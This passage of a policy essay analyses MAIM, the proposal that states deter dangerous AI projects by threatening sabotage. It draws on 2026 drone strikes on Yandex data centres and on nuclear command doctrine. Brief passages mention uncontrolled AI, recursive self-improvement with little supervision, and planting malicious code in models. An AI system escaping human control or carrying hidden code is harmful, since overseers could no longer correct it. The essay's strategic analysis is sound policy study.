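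In October, Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centres in four days. Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, a large cloud business and YandexGPT, one of the country's leading AI models. The information on damage in this table comes from Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026), and the locations of the supercomputers come from Tom's Hardware.

| Date | Site | Damage | AI supercomputers there |
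|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo | Fire, whole site shut down | Two |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Site partly offline | None |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Whole site shut down | One |

President Zelensky explained the first strike as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* quotes him as saying "We always respond in mirror-like fashion," but notes that he did not explicitly claim the strikes. It was unclear at first whether Yandex was the target, because the Sasovo data centre stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defence industry and is under British sanctions, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. Strikes on two more Yandex sites within three days make it likely that the data centre was at least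 one of the intended targets.

Accounts of the disruption from the Sasovo strike differ. Yandex said its core consumer services were unaffected, and public monitors showed no widespread outage of those services in the first hours. But users reported problems with its email, file storage and payments, and a monitoring service recorded 58,268 complaints in a day. Many other organisations relied on Yandex's cloud, and UNN's *An attack by Ukrainian drones shut down two of Yandex's data centers* lists major banks, Russian Railways websites, state media and grocery retailers among those affected. A state-owned bus company near Moscow had to stop selling tickets online.

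Yandex did not say when the Kaluga site would reopen. On the day of the Sasovo fire, it could not say whether the equipment there could be repaired. Early reports describe interrupted services, not permanent data loss. IBC World News' *Ukraine Strikes Yandex Data Centre in Russia* reports that Yandex arranged for other cloud providers to take over some of its customers' data and services.

Yandex's spare capacity helped less with each strike. The company has five large data centres, four in Russia and one in Finland, and Ukraine had hit three of those in Russia. After the first strike, Yandex advised customers to move to its other sites. After the third, it called its remaining capacity unstable and recommended that customers use any other recovery plan they had. Spare data centres, like spare headquarters in nuclear command, offer limited protection against an enemy who can attack them all.

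The strikes may also have set back Russian AI research. Yandex used the two supercomputers at Sasovo to train YandexGPT, but had not said whether they survived. According to Tom's Hardware, they probably did not, but this is based only on the size of the fire. The supercomputers' American chips would be hard to replace under sanctions, and Yandex might have to train future models on Chinese infrastructure.

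Yandex was still not close to dominating AI. The more powerful of the two machines ranked 19th in the world in 2021 but would now rank 101st. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main domestic rival in AI, estimates that Russian developers are six to nine months behind those in America and China. Martin cites a Kremlin-aligned university that puts the gap at three to five years.

The following week, Ukraine hit a data centre that Sberbank was building. The Kremlin had already told operators to prepare for drones, and in August President Putin had given the state power to take over critical infrastructure that it considered poorly protected. Russian companies were discussing with the government whether to build data centres in friendly countries. Any Russian retaliation for the Yandex strikes would be hard to distinguish from Russia's existing campaign against Ukrainian data centres.

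### Exposed buildings and distant customers

Martin says data centres are vulnerable because they are large, stay in one place and have systems that depend on one another. A conventional data centre covers about 100,000 square feet, and those that train the most advanced AI can be much larger. An attacker can shut down a data centre without destroying its servers by cutting off its power or cooling. Mint adds that existing security standards mostly deal with intruders rather than attacks from the air.

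These facts support one premise of MAIM, that data centres are easy to damage. Cheap drones shut down large sites in both wars. But the companies' defences were weak by military standards, and a data centre deep inside China or the United States would be much harder to reach.

The proposal to build data centres far from cities looks less adequate after these strikes. Yandex reported no casualties at any of its three sites, yet people across Russia had trouble with payments, email and navigation. Building in remote areas can reduce casualties, but it doesn't protect people who rely on a data centre from hundreds of miles away. Two of the Yandex sites supported both AI training and everyday cloud services, so an attack aimed at one would also disrupt the other. To spare civilians, states would have to separate the most dangerous AI projects from ordinary computing as well as from cities.

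States that agreed to separation would show their rivals exactly which buildings to attack. They would also remove one reason for restraint, since an attacker would no longer have to worry about shutting down a bank or a hospital's records.

Backups also protect cloud services better than they protect AI projects. Many of Amazon's customers could quickly copy their data and rent servers in another region. A company training a large AI model can also keep copies of it elsewhere, but to continue training it needs a large cluster of specialised chips, which small local data centres can't replace. If the country had other large clusters, the government could take them over from private companies and continue the training there. A successful strike would therefore be more likely to delay a major power's AI project than to end it, and the attacker might have to strike again.

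### Why these strikes do not test the proposals

Iran and Ukraine were each already at war when they attacked AI infrastructure in 2026. Ukraine's drone strike on Yandex added a new kind of target to a war in its fifth year, but an American missile strike on a Chinese data centre could start a war between two nuclear powers. The 2026 attacks are therefore weak evidence of whether a government would strike a rival's AI infrastructure in peacetime, or how the rival would respond.

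Neither attacker was trying to stop a dangerous AI project. Under a MAIM threat, a state can avoid sabotage by keeping its AI work within limits. Zelensky's remark about responding in kind implied a different condition, that Russia should leave Ukrainian data centres alone, which Russia could have met without changing YandexGPT.

The attackers who struck Sasovo and the Amazon sites also needed less information than MAIM would require. They had to know where the buildings were, whereas a government deciding whether to sabotage an AI project would have to know what the computers inside were doing, how soon the project might succeed and whether copies of the work existed elsewhere.

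Of these cases, Stargate UAE comes closest to coercion over AI. Iran has explicitly threatened this planned AI data centre campus in the Emirates, which its backers first intended to cover ten square miles. According to Martin, the project is reportedly under review. This suggests that threats and nearby strikes can change where companies build AI infrastructure. But investors have good reason to avoid a war zone whatever they think of superintelligence, and moving the campus to a safer country would not slow AI development much.

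## Whether strikes on AI infrastructure face the same trade

Under MAIM, a government would stay ready to sabotage a rival's AI project, perhaps for years, and hold back unless the project became dangerous. A nuclear force has a similar task, so the always/never dilemma might apply to sabotage as well. The case for thinking so rests on four premises:

1. Failing to stop a dangerous project would be catastrophic.
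2. A wrongful strike would be catastrophic.
3. Getting ready to strike makes a wrongful strike more likely.
4. The government can recognise a dangerous project in time.

The first three conditions are adapted from those that produce the dilemma in other weapons. The fourth is new, because a preventive strike has to come before the harm. The argument is reconstructed from the nuclear cases and the debate over MAIM, and does not appear in this form in the MAIM proposal or in its critics' responses.

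### What a state risks by not striking

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) restate the case for the first premise. They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. They think its rivals could not rely on promises that it would use this power peacefully.

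A small lead could become decisive if AI systems take over AI research, a process that *Superintelligence Strategy* calls intelligence recursion. A country that started a few months before its rival might finish far ahead. People would supervise the process very little, so there is also a risk that nobody could control the result.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. They point out that progress may stay gradual enough for nobody to get far ahead. They estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025. A country that fell behind could also steal the leader's model, which is a set of computer files. And they think a nuclear power could probably protect its weapons well enough to retaliate even against a state with superintelligence.

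The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. An attacker could not test a disarming strike on a real arsenal beforehand, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its command computers from outside networks. Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge advantage from AI could not safely invade a nuclear power.

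These objections apply more to domination than to loss of control. Missile submarines may deter a government that has superintelligence, but they might not deter an AI system that no government controls.

Leaders may act on the fear of domination even if Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, so a groundless fear could still start a war. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a separate essay by Delaney, puts the chance at about 70 per cent that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. Delaney defines this as the Communist Party falling or China ceasing to be a great power. The figure is his personal judgement.

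The "always" demand covers only strikes that leaders have ordered, so the dilemma depends on how much harm follows if an ordered strike fails.

Even a successful strike might only delay AI development. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, draws on two tabletop exercises in which players act out an AI race. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. The essay's author had not yet seen a game in which sabotage, or even missile strikes, halted AI development.

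Suppose that a country's computing power doubles every year, and that an attack destroys 90 per cent of it but spares the factories that supply new chips. Deliveries over the next 11 months would make up the loss. To gain more time, the attacker would have to hit the factories or keep striking.

Failure to stop an AI project therefore comes in degrees. If a hacker's first attempt delays the project by two days instead of two months, the hacker can usually try again. A failed strike is catastrophic only if the project is about to succeed and no time remains for another attempt.

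### What a wrongful strike would cost

If an attacker misjudged an AI project and sabotaged it, the owner might lose only some time and money. Developers monitor a model closely as it trains, and MIRI notes that they can restart the training or return to the last undamaged copy. Delaney raises a possibility that would be harder to undo, in which an attacker hides malicious code in a model, or merely claims to have done so, and the owner then refuses to trust the model with military work.

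Attacks on power and cooling systems are riskier, partly because the victim decides how serious they are. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open the option of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Cutting the power to one data centre is unlikely to provoke one, but malicious software could spread from there to a grid that also supplies hospitals and military bases.

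Missiles fired at a nuclear power's AI project could start a nuclear war whether or not the project was dangerous. The attack might also have to be very large. Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A few missiles aimed at the largest sites would be easier to launch, but the project would probably recover sooner.

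Some of the dispute is about whether such attacks could ever be legitimate. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which appeared within days of MAIM's publication, called the threat to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that sabotage can be proportionate self-defence. But even on their view, sabotage is self-defence only if the project is a bid for dominance or threatens others comparably. If the attacker is wrong about that, it has attacked a country that was not threatening it.

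The second premise therefore holds for missiles and mostly fails for tampering with a model. For attacks on power and cooling, whether it holds depends on how far the damage spreads and how the victim interprets it.

### Whether readiness undermines restraint

Hackers usually need access to a data centre's network well before an attack, and a defender who finds the hackers' software during a crisis may conclude that the attack has begun. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. They offer this as evidence that states would be ready to carry out MAIM's threats, but it also suggests that each side will sometimes find the other's software in its data centres.

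Keeping missiles ready to strike creates less conflict between "always" and "never", because a large data centre can't move and training a leading model takes months. Hendrycks and Khoja write that data centres are also hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat.

A government that strikes preventively chooses the moment, normally while its leaders are alive and its communications work. Nuclear retaliation, by contrast, must still be possible after an attack has killed the leaders or cut them off. The nuclear cases therefore suggest that a government planning a preventive strike can keep the authority and the codes at the top and lose almost no readiness, which removes the main reason for pre-delegation.

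A rival could complicate this by hiding its project or spreading it out. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that developers might train models across many sites, build data centres underground or move the work elsewhere after an attack. A government that expected its target to disappear might strike while it still could. MAIM's supporters want states to avoid hardening that rivals would see as an escalation. But any country that takes the threat of sabotage seriously has a reason to protect its data centres, and that protection would make early strikes tempting.

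Sudden progress could also leave less time to decide. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, forecast in Kreps and colleagues' collection that AI would be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Britain's Zero Energy hacking tests shows how abruptly an ability can appear. The tests didn't measure how much AI speeds up its own development, but a jump in research ability could surprise a rival in the same way.

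Yet even a week is about a thousand times longer than the ten minutes a president might have during a nuclear attack. If a recursion took a week, the president would still have time to question the intelligence and give the order himself. He would have less time if intelligence agencies noticed the recursion only on its last day.

Mazarr warns of a related danger: a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to prevent the strike. The rival would therefore face a deadline without knowing the date, which would give it a reason to act early on weak evidence. Central control over the weapons would not remove this pressure, because the leaders themselves would be under it.

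### Recognising a dangerous project

Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI development with a nuclear attack, which a state can usually see coming and trace to its source. Some nuclear warnings have been false, but officers could check them against other satellites and radars. No comparable sensor can establish whether a training run will produce a dangerous system.

A rival could also advance in steps so small that none seemed to justify an attack. According to MIRI, developers themselves have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do, and can make it considerably more capable after its initial training. A foreign government has to judge these changes from a distance. The commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, in AI Frontiers (2025), argues that MAIM depends on such observation and that MAIM's proponents underestimate how hard this is.

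Suppose that 1 in 50 large AI projects is dangerous. Intelligence agencies correctly flag 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but also flag 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged projects, or about 16 per cent, are dangerous. The agencies are right about nine projects in ten, but harmless projects are so much more common that most of the flags are false. The result depends heavily on how common dangerous projects are. If 1 in 5 projects were dangerous, about 69 per cent of the flags would be correct.

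A government might strike even if there is only a 16 per cent chance that the project is dangerous. Suppose a strike does harm *C* whether or not the project is dangerous, and prevents harm *B* if it is. On a simple calculation, the strike is worthwhile if 0.16 × *B* is greater than *C*, which means *B* must be more than 6.25 times *C*. Leaders who believe that losing the race means subjugation or extinction may easily think it is. They will accept weaker evidence of danger if they believe the stakes are higher.

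A second source of intelligence would reduce mistaken strikes. If it were as accurate as the first and independent of it, and the government struck only when both flagged a project, about 62 per cent of its targets would be dangerous. But it would miss 19 per cent of the dangerous projects instead of 10 per cent. Choosing targets therefore involves much the same conflict between "always" and "never" as setting the sensitivity of warning satellites. The benefit also depends on the two sources being independent, and a rival's deception could fool both.

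A strike on one of the 98 harmless projects would be authorised but mistaken, so neither a coded lock nor a launch crew's two-person rule would stop it. A second official could help only by judging the intelligence as well as confirming the order. The main risk of preventive strikes is therefore mistaken belief rather than unauthorised use.

More time to investigate would reduce that risk, but slower AI progress would not necessarily make the period before superintelligence safer. In a collection with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure of one another's abilities. She suggests that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Brundage thinks that speed is itself dangerous because competitors neglect safety. Slower progress gives officials deciding whether to strike more time to check each warning, but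 it also exposes them to more warnings that they could misread.

### Why restraint is part of the threat

A threat of sabotage gives a state a reason to limit its AI work only if those limits make the state safer. If its rival is likely to attack anyway, the state gains nothing by complying. The rival therefore needs to convince the state that it won't attack if the state complies, as much as it needs to convince the state that it will attack otherwise.

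In the illustration, if the attacking government struck every project its agencies flagged and every strike succeeded, a dangerous project would survive 10 per cent of the time and a harmless one 90 per cent. A state that cared only about the value of its surviving project would choose the dangerous one if it was worth more than nine times as much. If fear led the attacker to strike half of all harmless projects, the dangerous project would have to be worth only more than five times as much. If the attacker struck 90 per cent of both kinds, any extra value would make the dangerous project the better choice.

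In these examples, the attacker becomes no less able to destroy dangerous projects, and its threat weakens only because it attacks more harmless ones. Rivals have less reason to comply with a government that strikes on slight evidence, even if it looks formidable.

The attacker's demand also matters. Rehman and colleagues object that a state that halts its AI development loses its programme, which is roughly what it would lose if it continued and was sabotaged. In the illustration, complying would leave the state with nothing, so even a 10 per cent chance of success would be worth taking. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals should tie their threats to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, to push developers towards safer ones. This answers the objection only if the safer methods leave the state with an AI programme worth having.

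The attacker must also limit itself. The intervention that Jacob Stokes wants Washington to study offers China little assurance, because the United States would be free to go ahead even if China held back. Delaney thinks an attacker that kept racing would probably provoke the victim to escalate, while one that was also willing to slow down would make a settlement easier.

The state in the lead could also try to offer assurance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war especially plausible if a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. Such promises are hard to make binding because the state might later be powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Delaney suggests that the United States could build its AI models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a model without this safeguard.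 He doubts that it would agree to constrain itself so tightly.

Inspections could provide better evidence than promises, but they could also create security risks. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were useful because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also act as spies. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

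Daley discusses an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring. The visits and computer records used to check compliance could also reveal weaknesses that the other side might exploit for sabotage or in a war. Better software for analysing the records would catch more violations but also expose more secrets.

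If inspections let the agencies in the earlier illustration flag 99 per cent of dangerous projects and only 1 per cent of harmless ones, about two-thirds of the flagged projects would be dangerous, up from 16 per cent. Assurance would also improve, because harmless projects would rarely be attacked. But about a third of the strikes would still be mistakes, which is far too many if the weapons are missiles.

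### MIRI's conditions, RAND's critique and the reply

MIRI sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that MAIM has difficulty meeting most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer several critics in one response, and their replies are relevant to all seven conditions.

| Condition | MIRI on MAIM | Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing a red line | Automated AI research is a very late place to draw the line | A recursion would leave months or years to respond |
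| Others can monitor the line | Progress is gradual and hard to observe | Inspections would make monitoring more precise |
| The threatening state can communicate the line clearly | The line is not precisely defined | Talks can clarify it, and some ambiguity is useful |
| The threatening state can carry out the threat | Sabotage would probably delay a project, not stop it | Data centres, chip supplies and security are all vulnerable |
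| It has the will to do so | Open attacks could escalate, though starting small may show resolve | States will accept sabotage more readily once they understand the danger |
| The cost outweighs the gain | A delay is a small price for possible world dominance | Slowing a project and raising its cost is still useful |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may outweigh caution | No state would seek dominance at all costs if it expected a strong response |

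The most useful disagreement between the two sides is about red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to very destructive cyberattacks without stating exactly what would provoke one, and that no rival seems eager to test the threat. That is a fair reply to the claim that every deterrent needs a precise line. But ambiguity only affects what the rival knows about the threat, and the government making it still has to work out whether the rival's project is dangerous.

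MAIM's supporters also argue that if talks fail, early acts of sabotage can show a rival what the attacker won't tolerate. This works only if the victim realises it was attacked and can guess why. If engineers blame a corrupted training run on a software fault, they learn nothing about the attacker's limits. Supporters are right that sabotage can stop a project without anyone knowing who did it, but anonymous sabotage is a poor way to communicate those limits.

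MIRI argues that the proposal for inspections is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but the threat depends on a red line that others can monitor, and they may be unable to monitor it without inspections. MIRI would instead draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can detect a large data centre more easily than they can assess a model's abilities, so they would make fewer mistakes about whether a state had crossed the line. But states would have to delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

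RAND's critics focus on how the threat would affect a crisis. In Mazarr's summary, they argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. He quotes their warning of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so closely that misjudgements become likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. They argue that states would spy on one another and consider sabotage even without MAIM, which would give them a ladder of escalation and a reason to accept inspections. They are right that states would fear a rival's AI whether or not anyone adopted their proposal. But a government that adopts it would prepare more attacks and declare that it is willing to carry them out. MAIM therefore has to be safer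 than both doing nothing and other ways of managing the race.

Mazarr proposes one such alternative, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, monitor each other's progress and make their own societies harder to disrupt. They would also disperse and protect their data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making AI systems more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Both plans follow the nuclear practice of preparing to survive an attack instead of trying to strike first.

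Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and advance unevenly from field to field, and his plan depends on this. If he is right, no single moment would justify a preventive war, and resilience is the better policy. If recursive self-improvement could produce a decisive lead within months, a promise not to interfere would be much harder to keep. When Mazarr wrote, neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to expect a moment that would justify preventive war, though Stokes has since urged American agencies to study strikes.

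Delaney roughly estimates a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would slow AI development. He multiplies three probabilities: a 70 per cent chance that China expects disempowerment, about a 60 per cent chance that, if so, it would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. He treats the three judgements as largely independent, although he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

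### Verdicts on three kinds of strike

The verdicts that follow are inferences from the four premises and the nuclear record, not conclusions that either side in the debate has reached.

**Cyber sabotage** faces a weak form of the always/never dilemma that grows stronger as a rival's project nears success. For most of the project, hackers can retry a failed attack, and the victim can repair the damage from a mistaken one. Near the end, the attacker may have only one chance and may lose access to the network at any moment. Officers would then have reason to ask for permission to act on their own. A government could reduce the danger by planting only the means of access in advance and sending the destructive code with the attack order. This resembles keeping nuclear cores in a separate vault and has the same drawback, because the code might not arrive in time.

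**Covert physical sabotage** comes closer to the nuclear problem of keeping control over people who already have the means to act. An insider who can damage a cooling system can do so without an order, and his government has no equivalent of a nuclear weapon's coded lock to stop him. Contacting him often enough to keep control might expose him, so the government may instead give him standing instructions and trust him to follow them, as it might with a submarine captain. Damaging a cooling system will probably not start a war, but Delaney's list of possible attacks also includes blowing up data centres and assassinating leading AI researchers. If agents had instructions to kill, a wrongful attack would be intolerable, and the dilemma would apply much more strongly.

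**Open attack** is the most dangerous of the three, but the always/never dilemma hardly applies to it. A president can keep full control of the missiles without making an ordered strike much less likely to work, because nobody has to launch it within minutes or after his death. The danger is that he will order an attack on a harmless project, or start a nuclear war to delay one by a few months. Requiring another elected official to agree would reduce readiness only slightly, because a government that has watched a data centre for months can usually take another day to debate what is inside.
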